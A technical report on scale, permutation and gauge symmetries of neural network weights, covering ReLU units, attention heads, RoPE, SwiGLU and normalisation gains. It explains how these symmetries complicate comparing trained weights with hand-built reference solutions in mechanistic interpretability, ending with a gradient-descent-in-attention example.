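# Scale symmetries in neural network weights and how they affect tests of mechanistic interpretability claims

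## How different weights can compute the same function

A scale symmetry of a neural network is a change that multiplies some weights by a factor and adjusts others to compensate, so that the network still gives the same output for every input. Mathematicians were already studying closely related changes around 1990. These symmetries affect one kind of interpretability test, in which a researcher claims that a trained network has learned a certain algorithm, writes by hand the weights that would run it (a reference solution), and compares them with the trained weights. If the network could perform the same computation at any of infinitely many scales, comparing the raw weights may well measure only the scale that training happened to produce.

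### Weights, layers and claims about them

A neural network turns one list of numbers into another through a series of layers, each made up of units. A unit multiplies each number it receives by a weight, sums the products, adds another number called its bias, and passes the total through a fixed activation function. A common choice is ReLU(z) = max(0, z), which keeps positive numbers and replaces negative ones with zero. The layers between input and output are called hidden layers. Training starts from random weights and biases and adjusts them until the outputs fit the data. A number called the random seed sets the starting values and the order of the data, so two runs with different seeds end at different weights.

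Once training stops, a network's weights determine its output for every input, but they don't describe the computation in a way that a person could use. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, observes that people specify how a model learns but not what it learns. Mechanistic interpretability tries to find out what the model has learned. *Unboxing the Black Box* (2025) defines it as studying a network's inner computations and translating them into algorithms that humans can understand. A mechanistic interpretability claim is therefore a claim that a network gets its answers by running a particular procedure, for instance that a small transformer runs gradient descent on the examples in its input. However, *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* (2026) notes that the field does not yet share a formal account of what counts as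 a mechanistic description.

### Behaviour and mechanism

Two networks behave the same way if they return the same outputs for the same inputs, even if they compute those outputs through different steps. Claims about mechanism concern those steps. For example, one program can sort lists by swapping neighbouring items and another by merging sorted halves. Both sort every list correctly, so their outputs can't show which method each one uses.

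Trained networks that behave the same can also differ internally. *Same behavior, different mechanism* (He, Wu and colleagues, 2026) examined 30 small recurrent networks that track, with 100% accuracy, whether a string of bits contains an odd or even number of ones. The researchers replaced the activity of a few hidden units with those units' activity on a different input. They looked for the smallest group of units whose replacement made the answer follow the other input more than 90% of the time. Ten networks needed two units, nineteen needed three and one needed four. The team ran a similar test on language models with the architecture of GPT-2 small, using the task of picking the right name to finish a sentence. GPT-2 small itself needed three attention heads (components that move information between words), while five models that shared a different training recipe needed two each.

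Two networks can be equally accurate on a task without computing the same function. He and colleagues also construct a recurrent network and a feed-forward chain that have exactly the same input-output relation at a fixed delay. No number of input-output trials at that delay can tell the two apart, but recording a single interior unit can do so at odds of 20 to 1 in about 17 trials.

So one has to look inside the network, but what one finds there is also ambiguous. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025) reports experiments in which several circuits reproduced one network's behaviour and several algorithms aligned causally with the same network. Reading the weights is appealing because they specify the network completely, and a reference solution gives a prediction to compare them with. That prediction is less precise than it looks, because the weights also contain details that don't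 affect the computation.

### Parameter symmetries

Write θ for all the weights and biases of a network and f(θ, x) for its output on input x. A parameter symmetry is a reversible change of the weights, from θ to θ′, with

f(θ′, x) = f(θ, x) for every input x.

This is the strictest of several definitions in *Symmetry in Neural Network Parameter Spaces* (Zhao, Walters and Yu, 2025). Looser ones require only that the training loss stay the same, or that the outputs agree on a particular batch of data. The strict definition is the right one here because a weight change that alters the output on some unseen input has changed the function.

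A scale symmetry is a parameter symmetry that multiplies some parameters and divides others. For example, a hidden unit might have two inputs with weights 3 and −2, a bias of 1, and an outgoing weight of 4. On the input (2, 1), its total is 3·2 − 2·1 + 1 = 5. ReLU leaves 5 unchanged, so the unit contributes 4·5 = 20 to the output. If the incoming weights and bias are doubled to 6, −4 and 2, and the outgoing weight is halved to 2, the total becomes 12 − 4 + 2 = 10 and the contribution is still 2·10 = 20. On the input (0, 2), the total is −3 with the original weights and −6 with the new ones, and ReLU turns both into 0.

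The bias has to come along. With the bias left at 1, the first total would be 9 and the contribution 18.

Nothing depends on the number 2. For any positive factor α,

ReLU(αz) = α · ReLU(z),

so a factor α on the way in cancels against 1/α on the way out. Mathematicians call a function with this property positively homogeneous. The factor must be positive because ReLU treats the two sides of zero differently. Multiply the incoming weights and bias of the example by −2 and the outgoing weight by −1/2. On (2, 1) the total is −10, ReLU returns 0, and the contribution of 20 has vanished. On (0, 2) the total is +6, and a unit that used to be silent contributes −12. A factor of zero fails for a duller reason: it erases the unit, and no outgoing weight can bring it back.

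Each hidden unit has its own independent scale factor. A network with two inputs, three hidden ReLU units and one output has 13 weights and biases, three of which amount to a choice of scale, leaving ten that can affect the function. In *Most ReLU Networks Admit Identifiable Parameters*, Grillo and Montúfar (2026) prove that for every ReLU architecture whose input and hidden layers are at least two units wide, the maximum number of independent directions in which the function can vary is the number of parameters minus the number of hidden units.

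Other activation functions permit other changes. *Sharp Covering-Number Bounds for Feedforward ReLU Networks via Parameter Symmetries* (2026) points out that scaling fails for sigmoid and tanh. For example, tanh(1) is about 0.76, but doubling the input and halving the output gives about 0.48. If the activation is squaring, doubling the incoming weights quadruples the result, so the outgoing weights must be divided by four. With no activation function, far more changes are possible. Two successive linear layers with matrices W₁ and W₂ compute W₂W₁x, and replacing W₁ by gW₁ and W₂ by W₂g⁻¹ leaves this unchanged for any invertible matrix g.

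### Reordering units and flipping signs

Two other parameter symmetries are easy to confuse with scaling. Permutation reorders the units of a hidden layer, moving each unit's incoming weights, bias and outgoing weights with it. The network still computes the same function, whatever the activation function, provided all units in the layer use the same one, because the next layer only adds up their contributions. Sign flipping negates a unit's incoming weights, bias and outgoing weights. It preserves the network's function when the activation function is odd, meaning that σ(−z) = −σ(z), which is true of tanh but not ReLU.

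Reordering units and flipping signs are discrete changes. A tanh layer with ten units has 10! orderings and 2¹⁰ sign patterns, which give about 3.7 billion separate sets of weights for the same function. Chen, Lu and Hecht-Nielsen (1993), in *On the Geometry of Feedforward Neural Network Error Surfaces*, showed that all such copies of an optimal set of weights lie on one sphere, because reordering or negating numbers doesn't change the sum of their squares. Scaling is continuous and can change that sum. In the ReLU example, doubling raises it from 30 to 60, and larger factors can raise it without limit.

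Scaling seems to preserve the mechanism as well as the function, because the unit responds to the same inputs in the same proportions and only the size of its signal changes. It is less clear whether the invertible matrices of a linear network also preserve the mechanism, because g can mix the hidden units together. *Not all solutions are created equal* (2025) shows that the hidden representations of a linear network can drift continuously while the output stays fixed, and that this affects how sensitive the network is to noise.

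The online notebook *Symmetries of Neural Networks* (2023) uses this sort of freedom to argue that if an equivalent network exists in which no single unit represents a given face, finding a unit that does is luck. Godfrey, Brown and colleagues, in *On the Symmetries of Deep Learning Models and their Internal Representations*, argue nearly the opposite for ReLU networks. They say individual units keep a special status because ReLU's symmetries only reorder and rescale units and never blend them. They also found that in image networks without an activation function at the layer studied, blends of units were as interpretable as single units. The notebook says their conclusion is backwards, but acknowledges that their findings call for a rethink.

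### When the function does determine the weights

Removing differences due to permutations, sign flips and scalings makes a comparison of two networks reliable only if no other differences in weights can leave the function unchanged. In 1990, Robert Hecht-Nielsen described how hidden units can be exchanged and asked when two networks that compute the same function must be related by these changes.

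Héctor Sussmann answered it in 1992 for tanh networks with one hidden layer. Farrugia-Roberts (2023), in *Functional Equivalence and Path Connectivity of Reducible Hyperbolic Tangent Networks*, restates the theorem for one input and one output, where the network is

f(x) = d + Σᵢ aᵢ tanh(bᵢx + cᵢ).

A network is reducible if some unit has outgoing weight aᵢ = 0 or incoming weight bᵢ = 0, or if two units have the same pair (b, c), possibly with both signs reversed. In each case, a smaller network could compute the same function. Two networks that are not reducible compute the same function exactly when reordering and sign flips turn one into the other. Reducible networks allow other changes that preserve the function. For example, if two units are identical, only the sum of their outgoing weights matters, so weight can be shifted freely between them.

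Fefferman and Markel, in *Recovering a Feed-Forward Net From Its Output*, extended the result in 1993 to tanh networks of any depth, under conditions that exclude coincidences such as zero weights or biases of equal size within a layer. Their proof lets the input take complex values, for which tanh goes to infinity at evenly spaced points. The spacing determines a first-layer weight up to its sign. The corresponding points for each later layer crowd around those of the layer before, so the number of levels of crowding gives the depth. Someone who knew the output exactly could recover the architecture as well.

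In ReLU networks, rescaling doesn't account for every case of different weights computing the same function. For example, a unit with incoming weight 0 outputs zero whether its bias is 0 or −1. Phuong and Lampert showed in *Functional vs. parametric equivalence of ReLU networks* (2020) that for architectures where no layer is wider than the one before, there are some networks whose function determines the weights up to permutation and positive scaling. Grillo and Montúfar extend this to nearly all architectures, but also find whole regions of weights with further redundancy even though no unit can be removed. According to *The Symmetries of Three-Layer ReLU Networks* (2026), there is still no general description of equivalent weights for ReLU networks with more than one hidden layer.

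Suppose a test compares a trained network's weights with a reference solution after removing the known symmetries. If a uniqueness theorem applies, any remaining difference means that the two networks compute different functions. Without such a theorem, the difference might come from a symmetry that nobody has described yet. All these theorems also assume that the two networks compute exactly the same function, which is rarely true of a trained network and a hand-built one.

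### Attention and linear self-attention

The networks at issue in the rest of the report are mostly transformers, whose characteristic part is the attention layer. A transformer works on a sequence of tokens (pieces of text, or the data points of a regression problem), each represented by a vector x₁, …, xₙ. An attention layer lets each token collect information from the others. It first multiplies every token by three weight matrices to get a query, a key and a value:

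qᵢ = W_Q xᵢ,  kᵢ = W_K xᵢ,  vᵢ = W_V xᵢ.

The score between token i, which is collecting, and token j, which is supplying, is the inner product of j's key and i's query, divided by the square root of the key's length d:

sᵢⱼ = kⱼᵀqᵢ / √d.

The softmax function then converts token i's scores into positive weights that sum to one, by taking exponentials and dividing by their total:

aᵢⱼ = exp(sᵢⱼ) / Σₘ exp(sᵢₘ).

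Finally the layer averages the values with these weights and applies a fourth matrix, the output projection W_P:

oᵢ = W_P Σⱼ aᵢⱼ vⱼ.

The transformer adds oᵢ to the residual stream, the vector for token i to which every layer adds its output. Real models run several such heads in parallel and sum their outputs.

The four matrices affect the layer's output only through two products. The product of the key and query matrices, W_KQ = W_KᵀW_Q, sets the scores, and the product of the output and value matrices, W_PV = W_P W_V, sets what the layer writes. Some papers call these products Q and P. Inserting an invertible matrix and its inverse between the two matrices in either product leaves that product unchanged, much as in a linear network.

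Linear self-attention is the same layer without the softmax, so that the scores enter the output directly. Leaving out the constant 1/√d as well,

oᵢ = Σⱼ (xⱼᵀ W_KQ xᵢ) W_PV xⱼ.

Suppose the tokens are the numbers 1 and 2, with W_KQ = 2 and W_PV = 3. For the first token, the scores are 1·2·1 = 2 and 2·2·1 = 4. The values these scores multiply are 3·1 = 3 and 3·2 = 6, so the output is 2·3 + 4·6 = 30. With softmax, the scores would become attention weights of about 0.12 and 0.88, and the output would be about 5.6.

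### Far apart on paper

If W_KQ is instead 200 and W_PV is 0.03, the scores are a hundred times larger and the contributions a hundred times smaller, but the output of the linear layer is still 30.

Standard measures of similarity do not detect this equivalence. Suppose a ReLU unit has incoming weights 3 and −2, bias 1 and outgoing weight 4. Multiplying the incoming weights and bias by 100 and dividing the outgoing weight by 100 gives an equivalent copy, (300, −200, 100, 0.04). Doing the reverse gives another, (0.03, −0.02, 0.01, 400). The cosine similarity of the two copies is 0.0002, where 1 means that two lists of numbers point in the same direction and 0 means that they are at right angles. Comparing either copy with the original entry by entry would also show a large discrepancy, even though the units agree on every input. *Neural Compression over Equivalence Classes* (2026) remarks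 that equivalent networks in general are physically different strings of bytes.

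## Scale symmetries in attention and other transformer parts

A ReLU unit has one free scale factor, while an attention head whose queries, keys and values have length 64 has two free 64 × 64 matrices, which allow rescaling and more complex changes. Multiplying out W_KQ and W_PV removes this freedom, which is a good reason to compare those products rather than the four separate matrices. In linear self-attention, however, one product can still be multiplied by a factor and the other divided by it without changing the output. Common design choices such as rotary position embedding or learned gains also affect which changes to the weights preserve the output.

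### Queries and keys, values and outputs

The constant √d in the scores plays no part in what follows. Multiply the query matrix by an invertible matrix A and the key matrix by some other matrix B. The score becomes

(B kⱼ)ᵀ(A qᵢ) = kⱼᵀ BᵀA qᵢ.

This equals the old score for all keys and queries when BᵀA is the identity matrix, so B must be the inverse transpose of A, written A⁻ᵀ. *Transformer models are gauge invariant* (van Nierop, 2024) derives this condition while comparing transformers with particle physics, where a "gauge symmetry" is a redundancy in the mathematical description of a system. Several later papers also use the word "gauge" for parameter symmetries.

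For example, the query (1, 2) and the key (3, 1) have the score 1·3 + 2·1 = 5. If A adds the second coordinate to the first, the query becomes (3, 2). The inverse transpose of A subtracts the first coordinate from the second, so the key becomes (3, −2). The score is still 3·3 + 2·(−2) = 5.

In the simplest case, A is a single number c, so the queries are multiplied by c and the keys are divided by c. Unlike the factor for a ReLU unit, c can be negative, because no sign-dependent function is applied before the queries and keys are multiplied together. Kim (2026), in *Same Function, Different Gradients*, applied function-preserving changes of this kind to trained models, including two sizes of GPT-2 and a Llama-style model with 1.1 billion parameters, and the models' predictions stayed the same.

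Values and outputs work in the same way, without the transpose. If W_V becomes S W_V and W_P becomes W_P S⁻¹, then

W_P S⁻¹ Σⱼ aᵢⱼ S vⱼ = W_P Σⱼ aᵢⱼ vⱼ,

because the attention weights aᵢⱼ are plain numbers and S passes through the sum. S is any invertible matrix, and its choice has nothing to do with the choice of A.

It is therefore impossible to recover a head's four matrices from its behaviour, but in softmax attention the two products, W_KQ and W_PV, can be recovered under mild conditions. In *Equivariant Neural Functional Networks for Transformers*, Tran, Vo and colleagues (2024) proved that if two layers give the same output for every sequence of every length, the heads of one match the heads of the other in some order, and matching heads differ only by an A and an S of the kind just described. Matching heads therefore have the same W_KQ and W_PV.

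The theorem requires the heads within a layer to have different W_KQ. Two heads with the same W_KQ compute the same attention weights, so only the sum of their W_PV affects the output, and adding a matrix to one W_PV while subtracting it from the other changes nothing. The theorem also requires the products to have the highest rank that the head size allows, but this condition only matters for getting from the products back to the four matrices. Equality of the products follows from an earlier step in the proof, which shows that heads with different W_KQ can't cancel each other out as long as each W_PV is nonzero. Low rank therefore doesn't prevent this step from applying to reference solutions written by hand, whose matrices tend to copy one or two coordinates and ignore the rest.

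How much of an attention layer is redundant depends on the number of heads. Morrow (2026), in *Multi-Head Self Attention is a Parameter Identification Mechanism*, counts the weights for tokens of length E and H heads of size E/H. All the matrices together have 4E² entries, and each head has two free matrices with (E/H)² entries, so the free share is

2H(E/H)² / 4E² = 1/(2H).

That is half of the weights for a single head and about 4% for twelve heads. Morrow suggests this may be part of why splitting attention into heads works well, though he didn't design his experiments to test that.

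### Orthogonal matrices or all invertible ones

Papers differ on which matrices A are allowed. *Toward Manifest Relationality in Transformers via Symmetry Reduction* (François and Ravera, 2026) allows every invertible matrix for values and outputs, but lists only orthogonal matrices for queries and keys. Orthogonal matrices rotate and reflect vectors without changing their lengths.

The lists differ because François and Ravera multiply W_Q and W_K by the same matrix S. The score then contains SᵀS, which is the identity only if S is orthogonal. The A from the example above is not orthogonal, and applying it to both vectors changes the query to (3, 2) and the key to (4, 1), which raises the score from 5 to 14. Every invertible A is allowed if the keys are multiplied by its inverse transpose instead. An orthogonal matrix is its own inverse transpose, so the shorter list is a special case of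 the longer one. François and Ravera justify the restriction by saying that a general invertible matrix would need a compensating change in how the inner product is measured, but the inverse transpose on the keys provides that compensation. The product of the query and key matrices, which they propose to work with instead, is also unchanged by every transformation in the longer list.

The longer list is the right one for comparing weights. Multiplying by 2 is not an orthogonal change, so the shorter list contains no scale symmetry apart from a change of sign. A reader who relied on it would think that the size of W_Q is meaningful by itself. For a head of size 64, the orthogonal matrices account for 2,016 of the 4,096 free directions.

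Singling out rotations is reasonable when studying training. Rotating W_Q and W_K together does not change the sum of squared weights, and plain gradient descent started from the rotated weights follows a rotated copy of the original path. *Symmetry Breaking in Transformers for Efficient and Interpretable Training* (2026) argues that the rotations produce conserved quantities, which can stop one particular optimiser from making progress. But these properties concern how networks learn, and two networks can compute the same function without their training paths being related in this way.

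### Exchanging scale between W_KQ and W_PV

In linear self-attention a factor can also move from one product to the other, as it did when W_KQ grew from 2 to 200 and W_PV shrank from 3 to 0.03:

Σⱼ (xⱼᵀ (W_KQ/s) xᵢ) (s W_PV) xⱼ = Σⱼ (xⱼᵀ W_KQ xᵢ) W_PV xⱼ.

The symmetry holds for any nonzero s. With s = −1, every entry of both matrices changes sign, so the layer's computation doesn't determine even the sign of W_KQ. Multiplying out the products removed the ambiguity from A and S, but it doesn't remove this one. The product of any entry of W_KQ with any entry of W_PV does not depend on s.

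For a single head, this exchange is nearly the only freedom left in the two products, W_KQ and W_PV. With the query token xᵢ held fixed, token xⱼ contributes to each output coordinate a product of two linear functions of xⱼ, one from each matrix. Such a product determines its factors up to scale and order, and the order is ambiguous exactly when both matrices have rank one. For example, if each token is a pair (x, y), a head could compute Σⱼ (xⱼxᵢ)·yⱼ, where the scores are products of the x's and the values are the y's. A head that computes Σⱼ (yⱼxᵢ)·xⱼ gives the same sum, but its matrices are not rescaled versions of the first head's.

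A layer with several linear attention heads has additional symmetries that mix weights between heads. For example, we can add the second head's W_KQ to the first head's and subtract the first head's W_PV from the second head's. The extra terms cancel when the heads' outputs are summed, so the layer computes the same function, provided the heads are wide enough to represent the new products. It therefore makes little sense to ask which head does what in linear attention. In softmax attention, the theorem by Tran, Vo and colleagues rules out this kind of mixing.

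### What softmax changes

Softmax turns the scores (1, 0) into the attention weights 0.73 and 0.27. Doubling W_KQ doubles the scores to (2, 0), and the weights become 0.88 and 0.12. If the first token's contribution is 10 and the second's is 0, the output rises from 7.3 to 8.8. Halving W_PV would then reduce the output to 4.4, not restore it to 7.3.

No other factor for W_PV would work either. When the scores are (0, 0), the weights are 0.5 each at every scale of W_KQ, so the output stays the same only if W_PV doesn't change. But if W_PV doesn't change, rescaling W_KQ changes the output for the scores (1, 0). Rescaling W_PV therefore can't compensate for a change in the size of W_KQ, which in softmax attention determines how strongly a token concentrates on the tokens with the highest scores.

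Softmax has a shift symmetry rather than a scale symmetry. Adding the same number to all of a token's attention scores leaves its attention weights unchanged, so scores of (1, 0) and (6, 5) give the same weights. Zhao and colleagues list this symmetry among the standard ones, and it will matter for biases.

The exchange of scale between W_KQ and W_PV still holds approximately when scores are small. Take two tokens whose contributions are 1 and −1. With scores (0.1, 0), the output is 0.04996. Doubling W_KQ and halving W_PV changes it to 0.04983, a difference of about 0.25%. With scores (1, 0), the same operation changes the output by about 18%. The approximation depends on the contributions averaging to zero, as they do here. With tiny scores, softmax attention returns roughly the plain average of the contributions, so if that average isn't zero, its size reveals the scale of W_PV. Still,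 a trained softmax layer may be in a region where two quite different scales produce almost the same outputs, and treating the scale as exactly determined would then give too much weight to differences in scale.

Some designs replace softmax with ReLU applied to each score separately:

oᵢ = Σⱼ ReLU(xⱼᵀ W_KQ xᵢ) W_PV xⱼ.

Here the exchange still works for positive s, by the same property of ReLU that lets a hidden unit rescale. It fails for negative s because flipping the signs of the scores can change which tokens are active. For example, the scores (1, −1) leave only the first token active, while (−1, 1) leave only the second. If the layer also divides the results by their total, so that they sum to one as in softmax, then multiplying all the scores by the same positive factor has no effect. Scores of (1, 3) and (2, 6) both give the weights 0.25 and 0.75. W_KQ can therefore be rescaled by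 any positive factor without adjusting W_PV, and the scale of W_PV is fixed.

### Rotary positions

Attention by itself does not account for token order. Older models add a position vector to each token's embedding before the first layer. This changes the layer's input but not how the layer uses its weights, so the symmetries stay the same, as Tran, Bui and colleagues (2026) point out in *Functional Equivalence in Attention*.

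Rotary position embedding (RoPE), which most large language models now use, works inside the score. It splits the coordinates of each query and key into pairs and turns each pair through an angle proportional to the token's position, with a different speed for each pair. The two rotations partly cancel in the inner product, which leaves

sᵢⱼ = kⱼᵀ R_{i−j} qᵢ,

where the rotation R depends only on the distance between the tokens. With A on the queries and A⁻ᵀ on the keys, the middle of this expression becomes A⁻¹R_{i−j}A. For the score to stay the same at every distance, A must commute with all the rotations, meaning that the order in which one applies them makes no difference.

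The matrix A from the earlier example doesn't commute with these rotations. Suppose the distance between the two tokens corresponds to a quarter turn. The query (1, 2) becomes (−2, 1), and its score with the key (3, 1) is −5. After the change, the query (3, 2) becomes (−2, 3), and its score with the key (3, −2) is −12.

The matrices that do commute scale each pair by its own factor and rotate it by its own angle. The keys get the same angles and the inverse factors. A head of size 64 therefore has 64 free numbers (32 factors and 32 angles) instead of 4,096. Tran and colleagues prove that, under conditions much like those of the 2024 theorem, the queries and keys have no other freedom. They also prove that the freedom of values and outputs is unchanged. *Power law graph attention* (2026) adds that the underlying algebra is classical.

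RoPE removes most of the free matrices but leaves 32 independent scale factors in such a head, so dividing W_Q by one overall number isn't enough to make the weights of two equivalent heads match. With RoPE, W_KQ alone also no longer determines the scores. The change in the quarter-turn example leaves W_KQ the same but alters the scores, so a full comparison needs the matrix W_Kᵀ R_n W_Q for every distance n that occurs.

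### Shared keys and biases

In grouped-query attention, several query heads share one key matrix and one value matrix. If the shared key matrix is multiplied by A⁻ᵀ, every query matrix in the group must be multiplied by the same A to keep the attention scores unchanged. A layer with eight query heads in two groups therefore has two independent choices of A instead of eight, and likewise two for the value-output pairs. *Dead-Direction Conditioners* (2026) proves the query-key version for orthogonal matrices, and *Same Function, Different Trajectory* (Kim, 2026) uses one scale factor per group for the query-key pairs and another for the value-output pairs. RoPE restricts the choice of A within each group as it does for separate heads.

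Each head still has its own W_KQ and W_PV, which the symmetry leaves unchanged. With grouping, however, one can't rescale one head's queries without also rescaling those of the other heads in its group. The raw query matrices within a group are therefore comparable with each other, even though their common scale is arbitrary.

Many models also add a bias vector to the queries, keys and values. The query bias must then change by A, the key bias by A⁻ᵀ and the value bias by S. If the constant 1 is appended to every token, each bias becomes one more column of its matrix and changes with it.

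Morrow shows that softmax makes some biases redundant. The key bias adds the same number, b_Kᵀqᵢ, to every score of token i, which doesn't change the softmax output. Two trained models can therefore have completely different key biases and behave identically. This isn't true with RoPE, because the rotation makes the added number depend on the distance between the tokens. The value bias is redundant when there is a bias after the output projection. Since the attention weights sum to one, the value bias adds the constant W_P b_V to the output, and the later bias can supply the same constant. Neither argument works for linear self-attention, where nothing cancels a common shift and the scores don't sum to one.

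### SwiGLU

After attention, each transformer layer passes every token separately through a small feedforward network. Many current language models build this network with SwiGLU, which has three matrices, usually called gate, up and down:

output = W_down [Swish(W_gate x) ⊙ (W_up x)].

Swish(z) is z multiplied by 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ), and ⊙ multiplies two lists entry by entry. For each hidden unit, multiplying its row of W_up by c and dividing its column of W_down by c leaves the output unchanged. The up path is linear, so c can again be any number except zero.

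The gate matrix can't trade scale exactly with another matrix. If a unit's gate total is 1, Swish returns 0.73. Doubling the total gives 1.76, which is more than twice as much, so no factor elsewhere can make up for the change at every input. GELU, the activation function of GPT-2 and many other models, fails for the same reason. Kim therefore includes the up and down matrices of SwiGLU and ReLU networks among the pairs that can trade scale exactly, and leaves GELU out.

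The symmetry in an attention head can use a full matrix S, but in SwiGLU it can only rescale each unit by a single number. This is because the SwiGLU gate multiplies each unit by a different amount, so mixing two units before the gating gives a different result from mixing them after it.

### Normalisation and its gains

LayerNorm and RMSNorm bring each token's vector to a standard size before a layer reads it. RMSNorm divides the vector by the root mean square of its entries. LayerNorm first subtracts the mean of the entries and then divides by their standard deviation. Both usually go on to multiply each coordinate by a learned number, the gain. (Because normalisation divides out the size of its input, one factor shared by everything that the layers write can also be free.)

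Let x̂ be the normalised vector and γ the list of gains. The query is then W_Q diag(γ) x̂, where diag(γ) is the matrix with the gains on its diagonal. Since only the product W_Q diag(γ) affects the query, one can set all gains to 1 and multiply each column of W_Q by its original gain, as long as one does the same to every other matrix applied to x̂. In an attention layer, the other matrices are W_K and W_V. In a SwiGLU layer, the gate and up matrices have to be rescaled together in the same way. Doubling a single coordinate's gain and halving the matching column in each of these matrices also leaves the layer's output unchanged.

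This freedom is easy to overlook because it remains in W_KQ and W_PV. The scores are determined by diag(γ) W_KQ diag(γ), with the gains on both sides. If a coordinate has a gain of 2 and its diagonal entry in W_KQ is 3, its effect on the scores is 2·3·2 = 12. Comparing W_KQ with a reference solution without including the gains therefore gives an error of a factor of four on that entry, and the factor differs from coordinate to coordinate. LayerNorm often also adds a learned shift, which one can fold into the biases of the matrices applied to its output.

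LayerNorm also gives the weights a freedom that RMSNorm doesn't. It subtracts the mean, so the entries of x̂ sum to zero. Once the gains are folded into W_Q, adding the same number to every entry in a row of W_Q doesn't change that row's product with x̂. The theorem of Tran, Vo and colleagues doesn't exclude this, because it assumes that the layer can receive any input.

Some models normalise the queries and keys before taking their inner product. Each query then has a fixed length whatever the size of W_Q, and the same holds for keys and W_K. Multiplying W_Q and W_K by any two positive numbers therefore leaves the attention scores unchanged, without adjusting any other weights. The scale of W_KQ, which softmax attention otherwise determines, becomes arbitrary again. A more general matrix A must now preserve the ratios of vector lengths, which leaves only rotations and reflections combined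 with a scale factor. Learned gains on the queries and keys rule out most of those rotations. If both the queries and the keys have gains, only the product of the two gains for each coordinate affects the scores. Implementations add a small constant before dividing, to avoid division by zero, so all statements about normalised vectors hold up to the effect of that constant.

### Whether the list is complete

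In the NeurIPS workshop paper *Complete Characterization of Gauge Symmetries in Transformer Architectures*, Wang and Wang (2026) claim to have found all the symmetries of architectures including GPT-2, BERT, LLaMA and Qwen. For plain attention, they list one invertible matrix per head for queries and keys, another per head for values and outputs, and reorderings of the heads. With RoPE, the matrix for queries and keys must also commute with the rotations. Both results agree with those of the two papers by Tran's group, which makes them credible for a single attention layer.

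Wang and Wang report "over 1.1 million" redundant dimensions for a model with 110 million parameters. This matches the count for a model with 12 layers of 12 heads of size 64, which is 12 · 12 · 2 · 64² = 1,179,648. Van Nierop arrives at 1,473,409 for GPT-2. The additional 293,761 come from rotations of the residual stream. One can rotate the vectors that all layers share, as long as every matrix that reads or writes them is rotated too.

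The extra term is a problem for Wang and Wang's claim to describe a whole model's symmetries completely. They describe them as a product of separate sets, one for each layer, which can't include a rotation that all layers have to make together. The claim could hold if the embeddings are kept fixed, which also fixes the coordinates of the residual stream, but otherwise it is too strong. Their experiments on GPT-2 models with 124 million to 1.5 billion parameters don't show that the description is complete. Valid transformations preserved the outputs to machine precision, which confirms that the listed changes are symmetries. Invalid ones caused large errors, but a handful of failures can't rule out other symmetries. Tran and colleagues (2026) say they know of no complete characterisation across the layers of a deep model.

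In the table, ‖W‖ is the square root of the sum of the squared entries of W, and each row describes its component without the other modifications.

| Component | Free transformation | Invariant quantity |
|---|---|---|
| Queries and keys | W_Q → A W_Q, W_K → A⁻ᵀ W_K, for any invertible A | W_KQ |
| Values and outputs | W_V → S W_V, W_P → W_P S⁻¹, for any invertible S | W_PV |
| Linear self-attention, one head | W_KQ → W_KQ/s, W_PV → s W_PV, for any s except 0 | Every entry of W_KQ times every entry of W_PV |
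| ReLU attention, scores not divided by their total | The same, for positive s only | W_KQ/‖W_KQ‖ and ‖W_KQ‖ W_PV |
| Softmax attention | No exchange between W_KQ and W_PV; the key bias can take any value | W_KQ and W_PV separately |
| RoPE | For each coordinate pair, one angle for queries and keys, a factor r for queries and 1/r for keys | W_Kᵀ R_n W_Q for every distance n |
| Grouped queries | One A and one S per group | W_KQ and W_PV of each head |
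| SwiGLU, one hidden unit | Row of W_up times c, column of W_down divided by c | Product of that column and that row; the gate row |
| Normalised queries and keys | W_Q and W_K each times any positive number | W_KQ/(‖W_Q‖ ‖W_K‖) |
| Gain of LayerNorm or RMSNorm | Gain of a coordinate times c, matching column of every reading matrix divided by c | W diag(γ) for each reading matrix W |

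## Ways to remove scale before comparing weights

A scale correction rescales trained weights by a fixed rule, so that any remaining difference from the reference solution isn't just an accident of training. Researchers use several such rules, some of which leave part of the free scale in place, while others also throw away numbers that affect the network's output.

### A layer to correct

The running example here is one step of gradient descent on a regression task. Each example in the task pairs a list of inputs x with a label y, and a linear model predicts y as w·x. Gradient descent changes w in the direction that reduces the squared error fastest, and the step size η sets how far it goes. von Oswald, Niklasson and colleagues (2023), in *Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent*, wrote down weights with which a linear self-attention layer takes one such step on the examples in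 its input. Each token holds an example's inputs followed by its label. The query, the token whose label the network has to predict, has a 0 in the label's place. For two inputs, N examples and a model that starts from w = 0, the reference solution is

W_KQ = diag(1, 1, 0),  W_PV = diag(0, 0, −η/N),

where diag lists the diagonal entries and all other entries are zero. W_KQ scores each example by the inner product of its inputs with the query's inputs. W_PV adds up the labels in proportion to those scores. (The minus sign is a convention: the prediction is the query's final label entry with its sign reversed.)

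Suppose that training on tasks with five examples each produces W_KQ = diag(1.9, 2.1, 0) and a W_PV whose last diagonal entry is −0.2. If the inputs are uniform between −1 and 1 and the true w is standard normal, the best single step size is about 2.2, so the last entry of the reference W_PV is −2.2/5 = −0.44. If the weights are compared directly, the trained W_KQ appears about twice as large as the reference, and the trained W_PV less than half as large.

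### Comparing products

The first step is to compare W_KQ and W_PV, as von Oswald and colleagues also do, because the free invertible matrices in each head leave these products unchanged.

Comparing products discards how each one splits into two factors, which can matter for claims about learning. Zhang, Singh and colleagues (2025), in *Training Dynamics of In-Context Learning in Linear Attention*, analyse two versions of the same kind of layer. One has a single merged key-query matrix, which is common in theory, and the other has separate key and query matrices, which is closer to practice. A claim about how a network learned to run an algorithm may therefore depend on how W_KQ is split into factors, which can't be recovered from W_KQ alone.

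In linear self-attention, a factor s can still be moved between W_KQ and W_PV without changing the output. In *Transformers learn to implement preconditioned gradient descent for in-context learning*, Ahn, Cheng and colleagues (2023) prove that a solution closely related to the reference solution gives the lowest possible error for a single layer with Gaussian inputs, but only up to this same rescaling, in which one matrix is multiplied by a number and the other is divided by it.

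### Dividing by the mean of the diagonal

To settle s, von Oswald and colleagues compute β, the mean of the diagonal of the trained W_KQ, and then replace W_KQ by W_KQ/β and W_PV by βW_PV. In the example β = (1.9 + 2.1)/2 = 2, which gives

W_KQ = diag(0.95, 1.05, 0), with −0.4 as the last entry of W_PV.

The scores are now within 5% of the reference, and −0.4 is about 9% smaller in magnitude than −0.44. So the layer takes a step of size 2 when 2.2 would have been best, which we could not have determined from the raw weights.

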